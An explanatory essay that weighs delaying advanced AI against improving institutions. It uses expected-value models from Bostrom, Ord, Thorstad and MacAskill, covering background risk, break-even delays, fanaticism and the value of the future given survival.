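# Delaying advanced AI or investing in institutional wisdom: the expected-value arguments

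## The choice between delay, better institutions and rules for AI

The date at which advanced AI arrives, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work, depends partly on what governments and companies choose to do. Researchers who fear that its arrival could go badly wrong have proposed several ways to make a good outcome more likely. One is delay, which means any arrival later than would otherwise occur. Another is narrow regulation, meaning rules aimed at AI itself, such as testing duties, audits, licences, limits on computing power or bans. A slower way is to improve institutional wisdom, the ability of governments and other powerful bodies to form accurate beliefs, choose good aims and act on both. People who agree about the danger often disagree about which of these deserves the effort, and much of the disagreement comes from how they count the value of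 the long-term future.

In an online exchange between people worried about AI risk, one commenter thought the world far more likely to build advanced AI too fast than never to build it. But if all nations had banned it, along with much other AI research, and the ban had held for decades and more or less stifled the field, the commenter would argue for carefully relaxing the rules, as they already do for nuclear power. Another commenter doubted that decades were worth worrying about. They replied that slowing down for 1,000 years would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by about one percentage point, judged by the expected future years of a flourishing and technologically mature civilisation. They added that it might therefore be better to spend 200 years improving civilisation's wisdom and decision-making than to work only on "unlocking" the regulation of AI.

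In the exchange, "unlocking" means loosening a long-standing ban. The world therefore already has the 200 years, and the only issue is whether reformers should use them to lift the ban or to improve the institutions that will one day decide whether to lift it. In the wider debate, by contrast, AI development is already under way, and the argument is mostly about whether to pass new rules. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, for example, favours a strong international agreement against building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until someone can prove it safe. It regards light-touch rules as easier to pass in the meantime, but expects them to reduce the risk of misaligned AI only a little. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a more ambitious plan by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and his co-authors, sets out a policy pathway for delaying superintelligence. Lawfare, a publication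 on law and security, devoted a podcast to it.

The comparison depends on whether a ban on advanced AI is already in place. If it is, work on institutions has all the time it needs. Otherwise, institutions must improve before advanced AI arrives, and anyone who favours 200 years of civilisational reform must also explain how to secure that time, most likely through a rule about AI. The options therefore overlap more than the exchange suggests, because a long delay needs narrow regulation to create it and fairly capable institutions to maintain it.

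### Expected value and two kinds of risk

The 1,000-year claim is about expected value. The expected value of a choice is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good future is worth 1,000 units and a catastrophe is worth nothing. If launching advanced AI now gives a 70% chance of the good future, its expected value is 700. If waiting raises the chance to 75% but loses 20 units, its expected value is 730, so waiting is better. If waiting raised the chance to only 71%, its expected value would be 690, and launching now would be better. The more valuable the good future, the smaller the gain in probability needed to make up for a given loss, which is why people who expect an enormous future arrive at such long delays. A separate calculation is needed to tell whether a one-point gain would justify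 a 1,000-year delay.

The bad outcome in these expected-value calculations is usually an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. A permanent ban on advanced AI might require either halting science in general or constantly monitoring people and computers. Some opponents of permanent bans argue that either would squander most of what humanity could have achieved. If they are right, a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe.

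Transition risk is the one-off risk of existential catastrophe that the world takes when it launches advanced AI. Background risk is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, while advanced AI is on hold. Waiting may lower the transition risk because it leaves time for safety work, but each year of waiting adds more background risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) surveys earlier timing models, including one by Binder (2021) that consists of little more than the trade-off between these two risks.

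Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery carries a high risk of death. Without surgery, the risk on any given day is small, but it accumulates. Bostrom argues that humanity likewise has no safe option, because a world without superintelligence also faces some existential risk, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear.

The comparison is helpful, but it conflates the deaths of individuals with the end of civilisation, which an expected-value argument has to keep separate. The patient's untreated condition puts one person's life at risk. Old age and disease will kill nearly everyone now alive, but they do not threaten civilisation, because new generations replace the people who die. Whether the calculation should count ordinary deaths alongside the risk of extinction depends on whose good it is meant to measure.

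### Whose good counts

On the impersonal view, the good of people who may or may not come to exist counts as much as that of people now alive. If civilisation could last for millions of years, nearly all the people affected would live in the future, so delaying advanced AI by a few centuries would matter very little. On the person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction would still be terrible, because it would kill everyone, but failing to bring later generations into being would not wrong or harm anyone. On this view, the benefits that advanced AI might bring to people now living also matter a great deal.

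The commenter who offered 1,000 years for one percentage point was reasoning impersonally, since the calculation counted future years of civilisation and no living person would see the result. Another participant asked what "worth it" could mean here, and expected that people would vote against such a delay because they do not care that much about the happiness of distant descendants. This is a weak objection to the ethics, since a majority can be wrong about what matters, but it is stronger as a practical point. A 1,000-year delay would need political support through something like forty generations, each of which would bear the burden and could end it.

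Bostrom's conclusions about delay depend heavily on whether he takes an impersonal or a person-affecting perspective. He says that a paper he wrote in 2003 showed that very long delays in technological development could in theory be best from the impersonal perspective if they lowered existential risk. In his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he takes the person-affecting perspective and finds that people alive today should often accept quite high risks of catastrophe for the sake of an early launch. The two results do not contradict each other, and the 2026 paper is not a general verdict against delay. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom explains that he had meant to analyse the impersonal case as well, but set it aside for length and might never get to it.

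### What "delay" covers

People who argue about delay often have different policies in mind. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a debate on pausing AI hosted by Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, reports that the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a "pause" was, whether one was possible, or whether it would help. They came closer to agreeing on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban frontier models, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Smaller models could continue or would face a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration.

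A pause stops development for a time, while a slowdown only reduces its pace. A slowdown does not require a treaty or even a shared fear of extinction. Strict safety rules, legal liability or high costs can each cause one, and one leading country can make a difference by acting alone. Nuclear power and human cloning are rough precedents. An indefinite moratorium stops development with no fixed end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* defines such a pause as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable expiry date, and estimates the chance of such restrictions at between 10% and 50%.

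An indefinite moratorium need not be permanent. The same essay cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, and William MacAskill's suggestion that humanity might reflect for perhaps "a million years" before it takes irreversible steps. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting to build superintelligence eventually. Such a moratorium would still need quite different restrictions from a slowdown, because it has to keep working for generations, even after the technology has changed radically. Restrictions that only need to last a few years can target the large, visible clusters of chips that companies use to build AI today.

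The length of a delay matters at least as much as its form. The case for a delay of months is that the most useful safety work becomes possible once the dangerous system exists and researchers can examine it. Bostrom favours a short pause at that point. His reasoning does not support a pause of a century, because he expects the quick safety gains to run out within a year or so and progress to become very slow later.

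The case for a delay of decades usually starts from problems that seem inherently slow to solve. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that defending against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and when it works. Judging by neighbouring fields such as metaethics, he suggests this could take several decades at least. Someone who accepts this would see little value in a six-month pause. But a delay of decades is also hardest on people now alive, since a large share of them would die before it ended.

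The balance shifts again if the delay lasts for centuries. Unless ordinary medical advances greatly extend life, everyone alive today will be dead after the first hundred years or so, and a longer delay does them no further harm. But background risk keeps growing, as does the chance that the delay breaks down. The benefit also has to come from something other than a research programme with a known end. In the exchange, it came from the hope that civilisation as a whole would become wiser.

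Even a single model can produce the whole range. When Bostrom discounts future years of life at 3% a year in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait is about eight months under one combination of starting risk and safety progress, and 612 years under another. The 612-year figure assumes an initial 80% risk of catastrophe that falls by only 0.1% of its remaining level each year. Bostrom assumes a remaining life expectancy of about 40 years, so hardly anyone now living would see the launch, and for them the advice amounts to never launching. This has little in common with the 200 years of patient improvement that the commenter proposed, although both are delays of centuries.

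### Five quantities

The argument over delay turns on five quantities, and a rough formula shows how they fit together. If advanced AI arrives T years later than it otherwise would, the expected value of the future is about

(1 − b)^T × p(T) × v − c(T)

Background risk per year is b, so (1 − b)^T is the chance that civilisation survives a wait of T years. The survival probability, p(T), is the chance that it then survives the arrival of advanced AI without an existential catastrophe. Value given survival, v, is how good the future is in that case, as a share of the best achievable future. The cost to the living, c(T), is what people now alive lose by waiting. Safety gained per year is the rate at which p(T) rises. The formula treats b and v as constants for simplicity, though they probably are not.

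Whether delay is worthwhile can depend on small differences in background risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 50-year delay raises the chance of surviving the transition from 80% to 90%, and ignore the delay's harm to people alive today. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is about 86%, so delay is better than launching at once. If it is 0.3% a year, the chance falls to about 77%, and launching at once is better. The commenter who wanted to relax a decades-old ban had a similar worry about a 200-year wait. The size of the background risk is disputed.

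The value of the future given survival gets less discussion than the chance of survival, but expected value scales with both. A civilisation could survive the arrival of advanced AI and then settle into something mediocre or cruel. Delay can raise or lower the value of that future. Bostrom warns that a pause might go wrong if a strong control apparatus is created to enforce it and the future then shifts towards totalitarianism. Such a pause could raise the chance of survival but lower the value of surviving. Much of the appeal of investing in institutional wisdom is that governments that choose better aims might improve the future as well as secure it, whereas a duty to test AI models mainly affects whether the launch goes wrong.

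Bostrom counts the harm of delay to people now alive as 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or roughly 62 million a year. A death counts against delay only if advanced AI would have prevented it and the launch would have gone well. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill the same people anyway. That argument works if disaster is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but it fails at a 20% risk of catastrophe, because most of the people an early launch could save would live to benefit.

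In Bostrom's model, slower safety progress calls for a longer wait, but only up to a point. With a 50% initial risk of catastrophe and no discounting of future years, the best wait is 3.9 years if safety work halves the remaining risk every year, and 9.4 years if it removes a tenth. If it removes only a hundredth, the best wait is zero, because people die faster than the odds of avoiding catastrophe improve. That last result depends on his person-affecting assumptions, which leave out future generations. Counting them means that deaths from old age no longer determine the best wait, and even slow progress can justify waiting for as long as the safety gained exceeds the background risk.

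## How many years of delay a gain in survival is worth

On the impersonal view, the loss from a delay depends on how much of the future it uses up. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is the best-known attempt to weigh that loss against a gain in safety. It first argues for haste but concludes in favor of caution. Its conclusion is much stronger than the claim that a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival is worth 1,000 years of delay.

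### The argument from astronomical waste

The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom assumes that a technologically mature civilisation could use the resources of each star to power computers running 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could then support about 10^38 simulated lives a century, so each second of delay in settling it forgoes about 10^29 of them. Readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person can use his more cautious figure of 10 billion biological humans around each star. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives for each second of delay.

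These numbers matter morally only if three further premises hold. First, the lives must be worth living, which Bostrom regards as a weak assumption because most people think current lives are. Second, value must add up across people, so that the existence of many other happy people doesn't make one person's happiness count for less. It is enough if a significant part of what matters adds up this way. Third, a benefit must not count for less merely because it comes later, though Bostrom thinks the conclusion can survive some discounting of the future. Utilitarians accept these premises most readily, but someone who values friendship or achievement more than pleasure can accept them too.

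Even a small change in the chance of ever settling the supercluster outweighs any realistic change in the date, although the argument so far implies that settling it one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. An existential catastrophe would take away all of the time available, whereas the delays that people can realistically cause would take away only years or decades of the billions of years that galaxies last. Bostrom writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". He does not show the working, but 1% of a billion-year future is 10 million years.

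Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should minimise existential risk and give speed almost no weight. He was writing about space settlement and was not proposing a moratorium. His figure of 10 million years illustrates how much delay a gain in survival would be worth. Applying it to advanced AI requires assuming that delaying AI also delays settlement, and that the delay itself makes survival more likely.

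The exchange rate also depends on two assumptions that the paper leaves mostly implicit. The first is that two settled galaxies are worth about twice as much as one. The second is that the civilisation that launches after the delay is as valuable as the one that would have launched before it. The second is hard to accept for a delay of 10 million years, which is more than thirty times the age of our species. Anyone who thinks human values are so fragile that an AI developer could easily lose them should also expect them to drift over 10 million years.

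Bostrom reaches a weaker result on the person-affecting view. Sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each person, which he places in the same range as world poverty or disease. If some people now living might survive to enjoy a settled universe, they would lose far more from extinction but also from delay, so they would have reason to want speed as well as safety.

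### The break-even condition

How long does the future have to be for a given delay to pay? Suppose that civilisation will end on a fixed date T years from now, whatever anyone does. If it launches advanced AI today, it survives the transition with probability p and then has T good years, so the expected number of good years is pT. If it waits D years first, the survival probability rises by g, but only T − D years remain. Waiting pays if

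(p + g)(T − D) > pT

which rearranges to

T > D(p + g)/g

The commenter in the online exchange offered 1,000 years of delay for a gain of one percentage point in the probability of survival, but didn't give a starting probability. With p = 0.5, g = 0.01 and D = 1,000, the delay is worth it only if the future is longer than 51,000 years.

That is a short time compared with how long species usually last. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, notes that humans have existed for about 300,000 years, that a typical species lasts roughly a million, and that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion more. On these figures, the commenter's claim holds even if humanity never leaves the Earth, let alone settles Bostrom's supercluster, provided that humanity lasts about as long as a typical species.

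The same formula gives the break-even delay, the longest wait that a gain would justify. It equals gT/(p + g). The table shows it for a gain of one percentage point from two invented starting probabilities.

| Years until the fixed end | Break-even delay if survival rises from 50% to 51% | Break-even delay if survival rises from 90% to 91% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 200 years | about 110 years |
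| 51,000 | 1,000 years | about 560 years |
| 1 million | about 19,600 years | about 11,000 years |
| 1 billion | about 19.6 million years | about 11 million years |

A one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival is worth less delay when survival is already likely, because the good years lost to waiting would have been more likely to happen. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years is for the extreme case, in which the gain raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%.

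The formula understates the value of delay in one respect, because it treats the waiting years as worthless even though people would go on living much as they do now. If an ordinary year is worth a tenth of a year after a successful launch, the length of future needed to justify the same 1,000-year wait falls to 41,000 years. If an ordinary year is worth just over half of a year after a successful launch, waiting is better however short the future is, because launching at once would risk a fairly good life for an even chance of success.

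### Fixed and movable ends

All of this assumes that the end date stays put however late civilisation launches advanced AI. Ord's framework shows how much depends on that. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so that the total value of the future is the area under the curve. A delay slides the curve to the right and fills the gap with extra time at today's level. If the end is fixed, the slide pushes the last stretch of history past the end date. The cost of the delay is then approximately

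D × (value per year at the end − value per year now)

If a delay of D years also pushes back the end of the future by D years, the future keeps all the years it would have had and gains D more at today's level. On this simple model, a delay is slightly good as long as life today is worth living.

Ord mainly considers speeding up progress rather than delaying it. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a shorter treatment of the same idea, compares faster progress to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. If humanity's end also comes sooner, this is like reaching the best songs earlier but hearing one song fewer. In this analogy, a delay is like playing the early track twice.

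Both kinds of end are plausible. The death of the sun, an asteroid or a supervolcano would come at a time that does not depend on progress. A nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or a slow decline into bureaucracy would probably come at a certain stage of development, so a civilisation that reached that stage later would also end later. The essay objects that economists who praise faster progress usually assume an endless future, in which this problem does not arise. It does not argue that progress is bad or estimate which kind of end is more likely.

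If advanced AI would kill everyone soon after its launch, launching it a century later gives humanity another century. The waiting years should therefore count for something in the break-even formula, especially for those who think survival is unlikely.

If the date when humanity's future ends is fixed, Ord's approach gives nearly the same threshold as the earlier calculation. He measures a gain in survival by the proportional rise in its probability, so a rise from 50% to 51% adds 2% to the expected value of the whole future. If most of that future is far better than the present, a 1,000-year delay is worth it when 1,000 years is less than 2% of the total, so the future must last more than 50,000 years. This threshold is 1,000 years lower than the earlier one because he uses an approximation suited to small changes. He notes that for a species with a million years ahead of it, moving progress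 by one year matters about as much as changing the chance of near-term survival by one part in a million. He thinks the change in survival is much easier to achieve.

Ord's model shifts all progress together, but a ban on advanced AI would not. If science, politics and morals all stopped for 1,000 years, the same civilisation would then face the same launch with the same chance of surviving it. The gain g can come only from things that keep improving while AI is on hold, such as safety research or institutions. Ord calls this differential progress, as distinct from slowing civilisation as a whole. He is open to letting moral and institutional progress move ahead while some technology waits, but says someone would have to make that case separately.

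### The cost of starting later

If a delay merely makes history start later, the loss from waiting must come from something else, such as the expansion of space, which carries distant galaxies out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach galaxies within a radius of about 16.5 billion light years. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them pass permanently beyond reach each year.

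The loss is tiny as a share of what remains, although both it and Bostrom's lost lives per second sound like reasons to hurry. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. A million years of delay would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own group would remain. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses the yearly figure to reject what he calls a "grand strategy of haste".

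On these figures, the 1,000-year delay would lose only about one part in 5 million of the reachable universe. If the chance of survival starts at 50%, raising it by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point would make up for that loss. Raising it by a whole percentage point would justify a delay of about 100 million years, several times longer than in the fixed-end calculation for a billion-year future.

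The shares stay about the same whether spacecraft can travel at the speed of light or at only 2% of it. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a civilisation might never leave its own galaxy, in which case losing distant galaxies would not matter. The calculation also depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord adopts that model but warns that some evidence casts doubt on it, and that without the acceleration the limits would need to be recalculated.

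Discounting greatly shortens the delay that a gain in survival can justify. Economists often count a benefit for less the later it arrives. Ord accepts this for money, since people can invest it and later generations may be richer, but he rejects it for well-being. He cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when benefits to others occur, and a consensus among moral philosophers against treating people differently because of when they live. If the value of the future falls by only 0.002% for each year of delay, a 1,000-year delay cancels the gain from raising survival from 50% to 51%. At 0.1% a year, the same gain justifies a delay of only about 20 years. Bostrom's claim that his argument still holds with some discounting is therefore true for short delays and large gains, but not for delays on the scale he made famous.

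Background risk works in the same way. A risk of 0.002% a year, or about one in 50,000, would also cancel the gain.

If the end of the future can move, much of the calculation does not depend on how long the future is. Drifting galaxies, discounting and background risk each reduce the future's value by a percentage, and the gain in survival raises it by a percentage, so a longer future scales the losses and the gain equally. Length does matter for costs of a fixed size, such as the losses of people now alive or the restrictions needed to enforce a ban, which look small beside a billion-year future but large beside one of a few centuries. A long future therefore helps the case for delay less than people often suppose, because it makes only these fixed costs relatively smaller and cannot make up for even a small background risk.

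### Whether the future is long

Bostrom's argument assumes that a civilisation which gets through the present dangers will probably last a very long time. In his post *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad denies that people worried about existential risk are entitled to assume this. In the academic paper behind the post, which has the same title, he argues that across a range of assumptions, reducing existential risk is less valuable when the risk is greater. If the risk is high and stays high, humanity will probably not last long, so saving it from one danger preserves much less.

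His simplest model shows why. Every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of catastrophe, r, so the expected future is about 1/r centuries. If people remove a fraction f of this century's risk, they raise the chance of survival by f × r. Survival is worth 1/r centuries, so r cancels out and the benefit is f centuries. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century whether the risk is 1% or 50%, and removing it is worth just one century.

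The arrival of advanced AI does not fit this model exactly, because transition risk comes once and may be much higher than the risk in later centuries. Removing it could therefore be worth more than a century. But persistent risk afterwards reduces the benefit. Suppose civilisation survives the transition and then faces a 10% risk of catastrophe every century. It can then expect to last about 1,000 years, so raising the chance of surviving the transition by one percentage point adds 1% of that, or about 10 years. If the later risk is 0.1% a century, the expected future is about 100,000 years and the same gain adds about 1,000 years.

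These figures are the expected years gained, and the delay they justify depends on what happens during the wait. If the same risk applies before the launch, raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% justifies a wait of about 19 years when the risk is 10% a century, and a little under 2,000 years when it is 0.1%. The commenter's claim is wrong by a wide margin in the first case and right in the second.

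The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be in an unusually dangerous period, a "time of perils", after which the yearly risk falls to a very low level and stays there. One reason to expect a fall is that a civilisation spread over many planets and stars would be harder to destroy. Ord compares such a civilisation to a species, which can outlive any of its members. He adds that ideological conflict or war could still spread between settlements while they remain in contact.

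This reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. In *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, Harris puts the requirement at fewer than 50 centuries of high risk, followed by a risk below 1% a century. Even that may not justify a long delay. Suppose that after the transition the risk is 10% a century for five centuries and then falls to 1%. The expected future is then about 6,300 years, so a gain of one percentage point in survival adds about 63 years. If the risk instead falls to 0.01% a century, the same gain adds about 5,900 years. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries before the risk falls to 0.01%, the gain adds only about 61 years, because civilisation would be very unlikely to survive that long.

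Thorstad finds the arguments for such a sharp and lasting fall in risk unconvincing. The reply also creates a problem for supporters of delay, because the hypothesis that makes survival so valuable can also make waiting more dangerous. If humanity is living through a time of perils, a long delay may prolong it, particularly if advanced AI would help end the danger.

Assuming that risk stays constant forever also has problems. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online presentation of Thorstad's argument, pointed out that even a risk of 0.01% a century implies almost no chance of surviving for 10 billion years, and found this absurd. A civilisation may well have almost no chance of lasting that long, so the objection doesn't refute the assumption. But it does show that the assumption is a strong one, because it rules out nearly any possibility that our descendants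 will make themselves safer over those 100 million centuries.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes the point by appealing to uncertainty about how long humanity will survive. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving a billion years. It also compares two estimates of the yearly risk of extinction: 0.1%, from the economist Nicholas Stern, and a figure at least ten times lower, from Yew-Kwang Ng. Someone who finds the two equally credible should average the expected futures rather than the rates. A yearly risk of 0.1% gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and 0.01% gives 10,000. The average is 5,500 years, equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 0.018%. The lower estimate has much more influence on this average because it allows for a much longer future.

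The same reasoning can be taken much further. If there is a 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, that possibility alone adds 10 million years to the expected future, and one percentage point of survival is worth 100,000 years. This is a strong answer to Thorstad's simplest model. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, presents a more elaborate version, in which risk can vary over time and the value of later centuries can grow. But it is still uncertain how risk will change, and the optimistic answer gets nearly all of its value from the minority of possible futures that are very long. Many people distrust that kind of reasoning on grounds unrelated to AI.

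### Tiny probabilities and huge values

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. The passer-by is almost certain the stranger is lying. But however small a probability he gives to the promise, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call the willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize "fanaticism". In the online exchange, one participant complained that people who want to delay AI forever could "mug" everyone else in this way, and saw something similar in the treatment of nuclear power.

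Bostrom invites the objection by writing that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on timing. Taken literally, this would mean that a whole society should base its decisions on a one-in-a-trillion chance of helping.

One answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. This gives a reason to refuse the mugger, but any threshold is arbitrary, and many small risks that are each below it can add up to a large one. Another is to put an upper limit on value, so that a future a million times larger is not a million times better. That limits what the mugger can offer, but it requires giving up Bostrom's premise that value adds up. Some philosophers accept fanaticism instead, because they think the ways of avoiding it have consequences at least as strange.

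*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) replaces the rule of maximising expected value with a weaker one called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. The rule forbids only dominated options. It would settle few real decisions on its own, but it settles more when people are very uncertain about how much value exists in places their choices cannot affect. The paper cites an estimate that the whole universe is, with 99% confidence, at least about 7.7 times larger than the part we can observe, and the probabilities of far greater sizes fall off only slowly. Given that much uncertainty, an option that substantially improves the odds of a good outcome will often dominate its rival, but one that offers a tiny chance of a vast reward won't necessarily do so.

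A gain of one percentage point is fairly safe from these objections. It means a one-in-a-hundred chance of making the difference between survival and catastrophe, and people take ordinary precautions against much smaller risks. No sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities would exclude it. The future does not have to be astronomically long either. If it has a fixed end and there is an even chance of survival, 51,000 years is enough to justify the 1,000-year wait. The reply to Thorstad likewise argues that defenders of a long future do not need to appeal to tiny probabilities.

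The objection to relying on tiny probabilities can still apply. The delay as a whole adds one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival, but a campaigner with a one-in-a-million chance of bringing it about adds only one in 100 million. A government that could impose the delay by itself would add the full percentage point, so the objection is much stronger against a person choosing a career than against a state choosing a policy. The probability is also smaller if nearly all the expected value comes from a 1% chance of a billion-year future, because the chance that the delay secures that future is then closer to one in 10,000.

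The same argument can be made again after the first 1,000 years, for another small gain in survival from another 1,000 years of delay. If the future has a fixed end a million years away and the probability of survival is 50%, a further delay is worthwhile if it raises that probability by more than about 0.05 percentage points. If the end is a billion years away, the gain only has to exceed about one chance in two million. The first percentage point may justify a 1,000-year delay without relying on tiny probabilities, but a policy of accepting every worthwhile delay would eventually rely on them. This supports the objection about delaying forever, but it doesn't refute the case for the first delay.

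### Not knowing which way the effects run

Cluelessness is a separate problem that a larger gain does not solve. It is the worry that nobody can tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall. Some unforeseeable effects don't affect the argument, because there is no more reason to expect them to be good than bad. For example, a driver who lets someone cross the road might change the course of history in either direction. With a centuries-long delay, however, there are specific reasons to expect both better and worse effects. Safety research could lead to a better launch, but the present order could also collapse, and desperate successor states could then race to build advanced AI. These reasons do not cancel, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh them.

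An average gain of one percentage point can hide this uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long delay has a 60% chance of raising survival by three points and a 40% chance of lowering it by two, for an average gain of one point. If the chance of the good effect is only 35%, the average becomes a loss of a quarter of a point, and a longer future makes the delay worse instead of better. Few people could confidently say which estimate is right. The same difficulty arises for technological progress in general, since whether faster progress is good depends on what eventually ends humanity and whether progress changes when that end comes.

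One reply is that existential catastrophes are easier to reason about than most distant events. Ord points out that they could happen in our own time, that they rule out recovery, and that people can act to prevent them. A forecaster only has to judge whether a delay makes a catastrophe at the launch more or less likely, not trace the delay's consequences through a million years of history. This makes it easier to assess a delay of a few years, during which researchers could test a particular system. It helps much less with a delay of 1,000 years, because the forecaster then has to predict which institutions, technologies and values will exist at the launch, and those are as hard to foresee as other distant events.

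Another reply is to prefer choices that can be reversed. A civilisation that waits can still launch advanced AI later, but it may be unable to undo a launch. If people expect to learn more, this is a reason to wait even when they cannot say what they will learn. The argument is strongest for a delay that people review at intervals and can end. A 1,000-year commitment enforced strongly enough to last might be as hard to undo as the launch.

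## Whether survival leads to a good future

The break-even calculations treat the value of the future as fixed, so a delay can change only the chance of reaching it. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that more value is at stake in how good the future turns out to be than in whether we survive. He argues this in "Better Futures", a 2025 essay series published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

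### Survival multiplied by value

Like the earlier formula for delay, MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) multiplies the probability of survival by the value of the future given survival, but it leaves out background risk and the loss to people alive today. Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving, and that if it survives, the future will be 20% as good as the best achievable. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, while raising the value given survival by one point adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, four times as much.

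This arithmetic leaves out how hard each kind of improvement is to achieve. If raising the chance of survival by a point is more than four times as easy as raising the value of the future by a point, work on survival is still the better choice. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his position, since it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve the future if humanity survives. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

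His own estimates are further apart than those in the illustration. He puts the chance of survival this century above 80% and value given survival below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, removing every threat to survival would add 0.02 to expected value, while making the future as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising value given survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

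These numbers depend on a narrow definition of "survival". MacAskill counts a future as a failure to survive only if it is worth close to nothing, such as one involving extinction or permanent disempowerment. He treats any smaller loss as a reduction in the value of the future given survival. A civilisation that settles permanently for a tenth of what it could have achieved therefore counts as surviving, although strictly speaking it has suffered an existential catastrophe, because it has lost most of its potential.

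A delay can change both the chance of survival and the value of the future if we survive. Suppose it raises the chance of survival in the illustration from 80% to 85%. It would still lower expected value if it also reduced value given survival from 20% to below about 18.8%.

### A narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to define how good one future is compared with another. The best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than getting the other for certain. Someone who values survival at 10% of the best future must therefore think it no better than a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would choose survival over that gamble, and the essay accepts that its conclusion is not intuitively obvious.

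The argument for such low figures starts with moral flaws that people barely notice in their own time. Most societies since farming began have practised some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and many of their members saw nothing wrong. Today, tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year. Moorhouse and MacAskill then imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, living in peace on a restored Earth and beyond. Even this society could fall far short of what was possible. Its people might own conscious digital minds as property. If they gave those minds votes instead, a fast-growing digital majority might care nothing for what made human life worthwhile. The utopia's people might also stay in one solar system when they could have filled billions of galaxies with good lives.

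A simple model shows how one flaw could remove most of the future's value. Suppose that value is the product of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. If all five score 0.9, the future is worth 0.59. If one of them drops to 0.1, it is worth about 0.07. If each factor is equally likely to take any value, independently of the others, the average future scores about 0.03, and only one in a thousand scores above roughly 0.48.

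Independence is a strong assumption, because a society that thinks carefully about animals may well think carefully about digital minds too. If the five scores always rose and fell together, the average would be about 0.17, which is more than five times the average under independence but still far below the best.

The size of the target also depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. With about 20 billion galaxies within reach, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would then achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible. A natural response is to put a ceiling on value, so that a civilisation can come close to the best without using everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most ceilings do not help:

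- If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small for the ceiling to make much difference.
- If it applies to humanity's contribution, with separate totals for good and bad things, a tiny proportion of suffering spread over billions of galaxies can cancel nearly all the good.
- If bad things are subtracted from good ones before the ceiling applies, a very good future does become easy to reach. But one happy solar system could then turn a future of evenly balanced joy and misery from worthless into nearly ideal.

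These arguments concern what moral theories imply at enormous scales, where few people have firm convictions. Someone who would refuse the one-in-ten gamble can reasonably count that refusal as evidence against the theories.

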